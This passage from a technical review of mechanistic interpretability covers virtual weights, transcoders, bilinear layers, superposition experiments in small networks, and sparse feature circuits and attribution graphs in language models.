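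The correction can introduce new errors. Some tiny virtual weights get large TWERA scores because their features often occur together, so the ranking may reflect the data more than the connections. Both scores also miss inhibition. The fur neuron in the second section has a weight of −0.8 to the car neuron and can switch it off. When it does, the car neuron's activation is 0, so that input adds nothing to the score. A dependency matrix made from these scores would leave out the connection in those cases.

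Another solution is to study fewer features. For two-digit addition, Anthropic's researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without further correction. The resulting circuit covers many inputs, but only within one narrow task.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested how far such filtering can go. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP, and calculated every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The virtual weights numbered about 331 million, more than 100 times the transformer's parameter count.

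The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. This weight is plainly interference, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data and so the weight can only make predictions worse. The model still completes words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly because other contributions outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues distinguish a weight's effectiveness from its helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top ones led to plausible continuations in capitals,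 starting with "T" and then "E".

Effectiveness also revealed an inhibitory connection. One feature responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of code, but the direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. The largest positive weights, which would have suggested a different explanation, come from token positions and add up to a nearly constant amount. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. The feature gets its signal from attention to surrounding code, and the negative weights stop it from responding to spaces and tabs.

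Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, for a model whose training loss ended at about 3.33. Choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness worked far better than choosing by size. Even with 85% removed, roughly 50 million connections remain in a one-layer model.

A better filter would probably not help much. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive helpfulness on average, so removing every harmful weight would still leave many connections. Most of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still several million connections, more than the model had parameters. They suspect that the choice of features causes the problem. If the model treats all tokens that end a word alike,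 one feature for "end of word" could replace thousands of separate connections from tokens.

### Allowing only a few connections

Researchers can train the substitute to have few connections instead of filtering them afterwards. In a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, a mask multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1 during training, and a penalty pushes the mask towards 0. The mask is the same for every input, so it is a dependency matrix that shows which connections are present without needing a cut-off.

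The drawback is that each feature receives only what its few allowed inputs provide, instead of the model's real activations, so errors build up from layer to layer. In early tests on a six-layer model, the reconstruction error fell as the number of connections grew, but it stayed high even with no connections removed, and many features never became active. It is therefore unclear how much of this error the sparse connections cause. The mask also needs an entry for every pair of features, which makes it difficult to use on large models.

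According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues applied the same idea to the model itself by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, though this trade-off improved with model size. Drori later found that small circuits extracted from such models can misrepresent the models' computation.

Farnik and colleagues keep the original MLP and train the autoencoders on either side of it together. For each token, they calculate the Jacobian, a table of slopes whose entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in output feature i for a small change in input feature j. Their loss adds the sizes of these slopes to the two reconstruction errors:

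‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the input and output of the MLP, and the errors are averaged over coordinates. With 32,000 features on each side, a full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only k features are active on each side, so at most k² entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 when k = 32. In one test, training a pair of these autoencoders took 72 minutes, slightly more than twice the 33 minutes for a single ordinary one.

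On the language model Pythia-410m, setting λ = 0.5 greatly reduced the number of large slopes and raised the model's prediction error only slightly compared with ordinary autoencoders. Larger penalties eventually made the reconstruction worse, almost entirely on the output side. The features were about as interpretable as before. The slopes were much sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up structure the model learned.

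A slope only describes small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones. They reduced an input feature's activation by 1, where the median activation was 2.5, and in 97.7% of cases the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. This supports using slopes to measure how strongly one feature depends on another at a given token. The slopes can still differ between tokens. For example, the product x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, but its slope is x₂, so it changes whenever x₂ does. The method therefore gives a short list of dependencies for each token, which may differ from the list for another token.

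### Reading pairs of inputs from bilinear layers

A bilinear layer computes only products of this kind, and its weights contain all of them. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, compares it with a standard MLP. In a ReLU layer, each neuron's weighted sum is multiplied by 1 or 0, depending on whether the neuron is active, and the only general way to find out which is to run the input through the layer. A bilinear neuron multiplies its weighted sum by a second weighted sum:

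(w · x)(v · x)

Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of inputs, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ depends only on w and v. The layer has no threshold that could switch terms on or off.

For an output that combines several such neurons, we can collect the coefficients in a symmetric table called an interaction matrix, Q. With two inputs, the output is

q₁₁x₁² + 2q₁₂x₁x₂ + q₂₂x₂².

If the inputs are 0 or 1, the entries of Q distinguish the logical functions that the dependency matrix could not:

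| Function | q₁₁ and q₂₂ | q₁₂ | Output for one input on | Output for both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −½ | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A single bilinear neuron can compute XOR as (x₁ − x₂)², whereas a ReLU layer needs two neurons.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, extend this to features. They train sparse autoencoders on the input and output of a bilinear layer and rewrite Q in terms of the learned features. If neuron a has input weights wₐ and vₐ and writes pₐ, the interaction of input features i and j for an output feature with encoder vector e is

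Bᵢⱼ = Σₐ (e · pₐ)(wₐ · dᵢ)(vₐ · dⱼ).

Two input features with activations zᵢ and zⱼ together contribute zᵢzⱼBᵢⱼ to the output feature. As with virtual weights, only the activations vary and the coefficient Bᵢⱼ stays fixed, but the calculation goes through the model's own MLP instead of a substitute. In a small model trained on children's stories, the coefficients showed that one feature for phrases like "not bad" or "not good" depends on a negation and a sentiment together, much like an AND gate.

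The number of pairs is the main difficulty. With 4,096 input features, each output feature has about 8.4 million possible pairs, and many coefficients will again connect features that never occur together. Pearce and colleagues reduce the number of terms by rewriting Q as

Q = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the directions v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular to each other. The output is then a sum of terms λ(v · x)², each of which depends on a single direction. For most output features, the two largest terms already gave a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. The agreement was generally worse where the feature was inactive, so the short version describes how strongly a feature responds better than when it responds. Nor does anything guarantee that perpendicular directions have a clear meaning.

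Any loss of accuracy is in the model itself, because it has to be built with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reached the same loss as models with the more common gated layers when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. Sharkey cautions that the earlier comparisons he relies on used models of about 120 million parameters, and that it was not known whether bilinear layers would stay competitive in larger models.

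## Do small trained networks compute this way?

Small trained networks with one hidden layer learn overlapping codes for features, and researchers have read whole formulas from their weights. But most of these networks had at least as many neurons as features. Researchers have few examples of trained networks that compute more features than they have neurons, and they have had to reinterpret one of the best known.

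### Eight ANDs on sixteen neurons

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron on the formula

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR (x₀ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR (x₇ AND x₁₅) OR (x₈ AND x₁₀) OR (x₁ AND x₁₄).

The formula used each variable once, in randomly chosen pairs. The training data consisted of 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables. About half of the inputs made the formula true. The network received only these inputs and the correct answers, not the formula.

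The pattern in the learned weight matrix becomes obvious only when we put the columns of paired variables side by side and keep only the rows for neurons with a positive outgoing weight. In each of these rows, the two variables of a pair have nearly the same weight. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which form the feature channel code for x₃ AND x₁₁. The code for x₉ AND x₁₃ is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. The neurons in these codes have clearly negative biases, so they compute soft ANDs.

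Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four ANDs, so it responds about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, as to the pair x₃ and x₁₁. The two cases are still distinguishable from the code as a whole, because x₃ and x₁₁ share six neurons, while x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4.

With 16 neurons for eight ANDs, the network could have used a separate neuron for each, but it learned overlapping codes instead. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because there are many more solutions with overlapping codes than without, so gradient descent is more likely to reach one of them.

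### Positive and negative witnesses

The neurons with positive outgoing weights are called positive witnesses, because they push the answer towards true when they fire. Negative witnesses have negative outgoing weights and push it towards false.

In the network above, a negative witness usually has a positive weight for one variable of a pair and a negative weight for the other. If both variables are on, the two weights roughly cancel. If only the variable with the positive weight is on, the neuron fires and counts against the formula. Together, the negative witnesses approximately compute an XOR for each pair.

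Neuron 3 is a negative witness with positive weights for x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight for x₁₁. It fires strongly when x₃ and x₄ are on, offsetting the misleading signal from neurons 0 and 4, but its signal is much weaker when x₃ and x₁₁ are on.

Longer ANDs need a different pattern. For an AND of four variables, Adler and colleagues give the example of a negative witness with weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1:

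| Variables on | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| the first and two others | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| all except the first | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |

This neuron detects when one of the last three variables is missing, but not when the first is missing. A second neuron with its positive weight on another variable can detect that.

The negative witnesses can be essential. In networks with 32 neurons that learned four such ANDs, the codes on the positive witnesses stopped improving after about two passes through the training data, when the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only later, as the pattern in the table replaced many patterns that had two positive and two negative weights.

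About half of the neurons become negative witnesses when half of the training examples are true, but very few do when 90% are true.

### Recovering the formula

The weights of the 16-input network are enough to recover its formula. Adler and colleagues take the absolute value of every first-layer weight and pair each variable with the one whose column correlates most strongly with its own. Absolute values help because the weights of paired variables have the same sign on positive witnesses but often have opposite signs on negative ones.

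They tested this on networks of several sizes with different amounts of training data, using ten random formulas for each combination. Whenever the network had enough data to reach a low test error, the method recovered nearly all the pairs. This is strong evidence that the weights contain the dependencies. But the method assumes that every variable has exactly one partner and each pair forms an AND.

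The biases help identify which function a network learned. In ten training runs, the positive witnesses of networks that learned ANDs had an average bias of −0.61. For networks that learned a simple OR of all the variables, the average was 0.0079. This agrees with the rule from the second section that an AND needs a negative bias and an OR doesn't.

Codes can also include negated variables. One network learned a formula that contained x₈ AND x₁₇ AND x₂₀ AND NOT x₂₈. The code for this part was neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6, which had positive weights for the first three variables and negative weights for x₂₈. In two tests with the first three variables on, the network output 0.9999 when x₂₈ was off and 0.0015 when it was on.

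### An AND of ORs that became an OR of ANDs

Adler and colleagues also trained a network to compute an AND of eight ORs, the first two of which were (x₃ OR x₁₁) and (x₉ OR x₁₂). They expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and the output neuron to combine them with an AND.

Instead, most of the hidden neurons were negative witnesses. In the code for a pair, they had negative weights for both variables and usually a positive bias, so they computed approximately

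ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₁₁),

which is above zero only when x₃ and x₁₁ are both off. In that case, the first OR is false, so the whole formula is false, and the negative outgoing weights give the correct answer. If no pair is entirely off, small positive contributions from the other neurons make the answer true. The network had learned

NOT [(NOT x₃ AND NOT x₁₁) OR (NOT x₉ AND NOT x₁₂) OR …].

This is equivalent to the original formula by De Morgan's laws, two rules of logic. By the first law, "x₃ or x₁₁" means the same as "not both off", and by the second, "all of these are true" means the same as "none of these is false".

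The expected circuit may be hard to learn because the output neuron sums its inputs. A neuron that computes x₃ + x₁₁ outputs 2 when both variables are on, which can offset a 0 from another pair's neuron, so the sum doesn't reliably show whether all eight ORs are true. The learned circuit only needs to detect a single false OR.

The first section showed that two different circuits can give identical answers. Here we can tell from the weights which one the network uses, and it differs from the one the researchers had in mind when they wrote the formula.

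### How many clauses fit?

Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on increasingly long formulas to find out when the codes stop working. Each formula was an OR of 2 to 64 clauses, and each clause was an AND of four out of 32 variables. Half of the 20,000 training inputs satisfied a clause. The others contained only three of a clause's four variables, plus some unrelated ones. The results are averages over ten random formulas per setting.

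For all three sizes, training errors began when the number of clauses roughly reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting the neurons in each clause's code, which consists of the positive witnesses with positive weights for all four of the clause's variables. With 64 neurons and four clauses, codes averaged about 14 neurons. Codes shrank as formulas got longer, and errors began when the average fell below 1.5 to 2 neurons.

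A rough estimate shows why this happens. For 32 neurons and 32 clauses:

1. About half of the neurons are positive witnesses, which gives 16.
2. About half of each neuron's 32 incoming weights are positive, so the positive witnesses have 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. If nearly all were positive, a neuron couldn't distinguish four variables of one clause from four variables of different clauses.
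3. A clause needs four positive weights on each neuron in its code, so there is room for 256 / 4 = 64 such sets of four.
4. Shared among 32 clauses, this leaves 2 neurons per clause.

For j neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses, the estimate is jℓ/(16k). The measured average for 32 neurons and 32 clauses was almost exactly 2. For 64 clauses the formula gives 1, and the measured value was slightly higher. The estimate isn't a strict maximum, because clauses that share a variable can use the same positive weight.

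The number of neurons per clause can't be the whole explanation, because codes also arise by chance. If the signs of the weights were random, a clause would have four positive weights on one neuron in 16, so a network with 32 positive witnesses would have codes of two neurons on average. Comparing the trained networks with random weights is therefore more informative than the count. Adler and colleagues found that the trained networks had more all-positive sets than random ones in every case, although the difference shrank as the formulas grew. The training error also closely followed the number of clauses that had no neuron with four positive weights.

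It is also unclear whether the limit must fall at one clause per neuron. With 32 inputs, the estimate reaches 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons, but with 64 inputs it would reach 2 when there are twice as many clauses as neurons. Adler and colleagues kept the number of inputs fixed in this test. They also mention that networks can learn many more clauses when each clause has only two variables, because the codes can then overlap more.

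### Four ones in a row

Adler and colleagues trained a network on another task, one with no explicit formula. The network received 128 inputs in a fixed order and had to report whether four consecutive inputs were 1. Every example, except possibly a few that were all zeros, had six ones within a stretch of eight positions. The labels didn't show where any match was. With 128 hidden neurons and 10,000 examples, the network reached 99% accuracy on new inputs.

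Its positive witnesses typically had runs of four positive weights separated by negative ones. Adler and colleagues defined the code for a starting position as the set of positive witnesses with four positive weights in a row from that position. The codes had 12.77 neurons on average, and a typical pair of codes shared 2.35. Every neuron in a code had a negative bias.

They then tried to locate the matches from these codes alone. Their procedure marks a position as a match if every neuron in its code is active enough, using a threshold calculated from the neuron's weights and bias. It ignores the negative witnesses. Across 50 trained networks with 2,000 test inputs each, it gave these results:

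| | Network | Codes alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on inputs without a match | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| Missed inputs with a match | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Exact set of matches found | not part of its task | 82.63% |

The 82.63% accuracy includes inputs without a match, for which the correct result is an empty set. About half of the inputs had no match, and the codes were right on 93% of them, so accuracy on inputs with a match was about 72%. Many errors were small, such as finding only one of the two matches in a run of five ones.

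This is still better evidence for the codes than a visual pattern in the weights. The network wasn't trained to report positions, yet its hidden neurons usually identified them. The accuracy was lower than the full network's, which shows that the codes leave out part of the computation.

### The limits of these experiments

All of these networks have a single hidden layer. As a step towards deeper ones, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 neurons to compute several formulas at once, each with eight four-variable clauses. With two formulas, the network got both answers right on 97.30% of test inputs. Some neurons had codes for the first formula, others for the second, and 12 were negative witnesses for both. With three formulas, the network got all the answers right on 95.05% of inputs, and only three or four neurons were negative witnesses for all three formulas. With four formulas,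 which have 32 clauses in total, the error rate rose to about a third.

The researchers also knew the features in advance. They knew which variables belonged together and sorted the columns accordingly or, in the four-in-a-row task, knew what kind of pattern to look for. The column correlations needed less information, but still relied on the form of the formula.

Most importantly, the experiments don't show computation in superposition. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't really achieve it in the scaling test, since errors begin when the clauses outnumber the neurons. The four-in-a-row task has 125 possible starting positions, slightly fewer than the network's 128 neurons. So although these networks have polysemantic neurons and overlapping codes, they could have worked without them.

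### 100 functions on 50 neurons

Other researchers have looked for networks that do compute more functions than they have neurons. The oldest example is Elhage and colleagues' 2022 network from the first section, which used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. *Compressed Computation* objects that the network's hidden layer is also narrower than its input. This makes it hard to separate the problem of working with features that already overlap from the problem of having too few neurons to compute new ones.

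Braun and colleagues' 2025 network from the fourth section seemed to be a clearer case. It has 50 neurons for 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x to the output, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLU terms. Each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.

If each neuron computed only one function, 50 neurons could compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, because the input is positive half the time and the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error when its inputs were sparse, so it appeared to compute more than 50 functions.

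Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the residual connection. The model first embeds its 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, using random directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. When it reads them back, each input therefore contains small amounts of the others. The residual connection delivers (I − M)x instead of x, where I is the identity matrix and M is a matrix of mostly small numbers. The neurons have to supply the difference between this and the target:

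x + ReLU(x) − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The task thus includes an unintended linear part, Mx, which mixes the inputs. Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx so that they could change M. This network reproduced the original result, but with M set to 0 it did no better than the 0.0833 baseline on sparse inputs. Replacing M with a random matrix also let the network beat the baseline, and its advantage grew with the size of the matrix's entries, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

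To test whether M only helped training find a good way of sharing neurons, the researchers trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The error immediately returned to the baseline, so the advantage depended on M being part of the task.

In the solution for sparse inputs, the neurons read and wrote mostly in the 50 directions that M affected most. Someone looking only at the weights could easily have reached a different conclusion, because each function was spread over several neurons and all 100 received a similar response, about 70% of the correct size.

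Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully explained how the network uses M. A solution they built from M alone beat the baseline but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the results remove the main reason to believe that this model computes in superposition.

### What changes with a fourth-power loss

The simplified task without M still requires computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained networks on this task with different losses. Networks trained on the usual squared error computed only half of the functions, while those trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier studies.

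A higher power makes a few large errors more costly than many small ones. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 in one output or an error of 0.2 in 30 outputs:

| | One error of 1 | 30 errors of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1.2 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1 | 0.048 |

Ignoring a function causes an error of the first kind, while sharing neurons causes errors of the second kind through interference. In this example, ignoring the function gives a slightly lower squared error, but sharing gives a much lower error when errors are raised to the fourth power. With every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, the error was spread evenly over the functions.

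The networks trained with the fourth power used sparse codes. Each function had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. The input weights fell into two groups, averaging 0.34 inside the codes and −0.02 outside. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description in several ways:

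- They took the activations that one input produced on its code and placed them on the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of codes with the same length, the largest output moved to the second input's function.
- They replaced all the weights with a version described by the codes and just three numbers, one for weights inside the codes, one for weights outside and one for the scale of the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half of the functions.
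- They substituted codes of their own. The best of these, with five neurons per function and small, even overlaps, reached 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Without any effort to reduce the overlaps, the loss was 1.67 to 1.90 times as high.

It therefore matters little which neurons a code uses, as long as the codes overlap only slightly. These codes resemble the random sparse codes in Hänni and colleagues' theoretical constructions.

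The computation is only approximate, though. Active outputs are about 19% too small, which also reduces the interference on inactive ones. The exact sizes of the weights inside the codes are only partly explained. A larger model with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread the error over all functions, but the researchers didn't check whether it used the same codes.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a trained layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. But the example is a very simple feature circuit. Each output depends on a single input, so the dependency matrix is the identity. The example therefore doesn't show that training can produce such codes for features that combine several inputs.

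### Codes that work like a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a related one-layer ReLU network to output the set of tokens in its input. Each input was a random mixture of a few tokens in varying amounts. The network had to assign equal probability to each of these tokens and almost none to any other, even though the vocabulary had many more tokens than the network had dimensions. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

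The learned solution resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each token has its own code, which is a set of neurons, and the hidden layer approximately computes the union of the input tokens' codes. A token then gets a high probability if this union contains its whole code.

For example, suppose token A has the code {1, 4} and token B has {2, 5}. An input with A and B activates neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5. Token D, with the code {1, 3}, fails the check because neuron 3 is inactive. But token C, with the code {1, 5}, passes even though it wasn't in the input. A Bloom filter can produce false positives like this, but it never misses a token that is present.

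Gibson observed the same kind of error in the trained network. On rare inputs, an incorrect token received about as much probability as the correct ones, whose codes completely covered its own. Tokens with one uncovered neuron received much less. Also, the hidden neurons with positive input weights from a token were exactly those with negative output weights to it. This fits Gibson's explanation that a residual connection carries the codes to the output and the hidden layer only lowers the values that are too high, for example where codes overlap. All the values covered by at least one code then end up about equal.

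The ReLU network trained with the fourth-power loss makes small errors all the time, whereas this one is nearly exact on most inputs and occasionally makes a large mistake. Gibson can't fully explain the network, in particular how it gets the probabilities so close to equal.

### Every neuron for every pair

Training doesn't always lead to sparse codes. *Compressed Computation* reports on networks trained on the all-pairs AND task from the third section. Most had 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The neurons received each input directly, and a second layer of trained weights read out every pair.

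In the learned solution, every neuron responds to every input with one of just two weights. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to which weight each input has. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

| x₁ | x₂ | A: both 0.1 | B: 0.1 and −0.25 | C: −0.25 and 0.1 | D: both −0.25 | 4(A + D − B − C) |
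|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column computes the AND, which no single group does alone. Another pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four different groups. A third active input changes the outputs, so the readout averages over many neurons in each group to reduce the error.

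Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction averages only the neurons connected to both inputs, which may be a small fraction of the layer, while the dense solution uses the whole layer. *Compressed Computation* estimates that this makes the dense solution more accurate when few inputs are active. The networks still used the dense solution when they had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own.

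When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks learned little more than the sum of the two inputs instead of this solution. Others relied on the readout, and their first-layer weights hardly changed from the random starting values.

Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable one-layer networks with random weights already allow a linear readout of every pairwise AND, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Being able to read a feature from a layer therefore doesn't show that training created the feature or that a later layer uses it. Here, the two distinct weight values are better evidence of learning than the readout's accuracy.

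### Which tasks lead to separate codes?

The experiments give three kinds of solution:

| Task | Loss | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed OR of ANDs | cross-entropy | overlapping codes for each AND, plus negative witnesses |
| 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons | squared error | half of the functions computed, half ignored |
| 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons | fourth power | sparse codes for each function |
| Probabilities for a set of tokens | KL divergence | sparse codes for each token |
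| All pairwise ANDs | weighted root-mean-square error | every neuron used for every pair |

Only the two rows on the 100 ReLUs isolate the effect of the loss. They show that squared error can favour ignoring functions when a higher power favours sharing. This doesn't hold for every task, since squared error also led to the dense solution for all pairs. That task gave more weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair were active, so ignoring pairs increased the loss more.

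Whether a network uses separate codes or dense sharing probably depends more on how the inputs combine and how the next layer reads them. In the eight-AND formula, each variable belongs to only one AND, so the two variables in it can have the same code. In the all-pairs task, each input belongs to 99 ANDs and can't have the same code as all its partners.

The output weights matter too. Adler and colleagues' first network has one output, so each neuron has a single outgoing weight and can't count for one AND in the formula but against another. In the all-pairs network, each neuron has a separate outgoing weight for every pair, so the readout can add some groups and subtract others. A hidden layer in a larger network also has many outgoing weights per neuron, so it could support either arrangement. Its weight matrix would be much harder to read in the dense case, because no set of neurons belongs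 to one feature more than to another.

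## What have feature circuits shown in language models, and what do they leave out?

Researchers have traced feature circuits in language models for tasks such as matching verbs to their subjects, recalling facts and adding two-digit numbers. When they change the features in these circuits, the model's output often changes as they would expect from the circuit. But most circuits cover a single prompt or a narrow task, and they leave out parts of the computation, such as how the model computes which tokens to attend to.

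### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons or whole attention heads. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using separate autoencoders for each model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. Autoencoders never reproduce activations exactly, so the researchers added the difference to the circuit as an error node. In the 2024 version of the paper, they reported that this error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations.

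To find the features that matter, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the output with a number m, which here is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose a feature has the value a₁ on the first input and a₂ on the second. Its effect is the change in m when we run the model on the first input but set only this feature to a₂.

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every feature. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

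effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a₂ − a₁)

The estimate fails if the slope changes between the two values. For example, let m = ReLU(a − 1), with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at a₁ is 0, so the estimate is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. Here, seven of the ten points have a slope of 1, which gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. They found that the single-slope estimate was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

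The circuit contains the features and error nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold, and the researchers selected the edges in a similar way. To evaluate a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Faithfulness here concerns the model's behaviour on the task, not its internal steps. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, feature circuits of about 100 nodes were enough for more than half of Pythia's performance, and about 500 nodes were enough for Gemma's. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to reach half for Pythia and about 50,000 for Gemma.

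The comparison favours the feature circuits, because a single error node can contain a vector of unexplained activations. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream sharply reduced performance. The scores also exclude the first third of each circuit, where features respond to specific words that differed between the examples used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

The circuits that the researchers interpreted in detail explain much less. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, they studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and help move information about the subject's number there.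 Gemma also has features that track whether a noun is singular or plural until the end of its phrase.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to correct a model. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could learn gender instead of profession.

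The circuit for the Pythia classifier contained 67 features. The researchers switched off 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote language associated with women. For Gemma, they switched off 43 of 46. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

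| | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Features off, output layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The retraining used the same biased data. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features made almost no difference, so the researchers' labels for the features were informative. An existing method, which shows the classifier only how closely a text matches each of a list of chosen concepts, also worked well on Gemma, with 90.2% for profession and 50.1% for gender.

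This test supports the circuit's nodes more than its edges, because the researchers only needed to know what each feature meant, not how the features were connected. They also generated circuits automatically for thousands of behaviours in Pythia, but left most of these circuits unlabelled and described evaluating them as an open problem.

More recent work raises doubts about the nodes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and others constrained autoencoders' directions to stay close to their random starting values. On several common evaluations, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. The random features in the gender test came from trained autoencoders, so that test doesn't show whether the training was necessary.

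### How an attribution graph is built

Sparse feature circuits keep the original MLPs between the features, which makes the edges hard to interpret for the reasons given in the section on substitute layers. Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders instead. As *Circuit Tracing* describes, building a graph for one prompt takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention scores and scaling factors. These stay fixed from now on.
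2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. At each layer, add the difference from the original output as an error node.
3. Calculate the edges. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature times the strength of all direct paths to the target, including paths through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any constant bias.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
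5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the fourth step is essential. To measure influence, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, then

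A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

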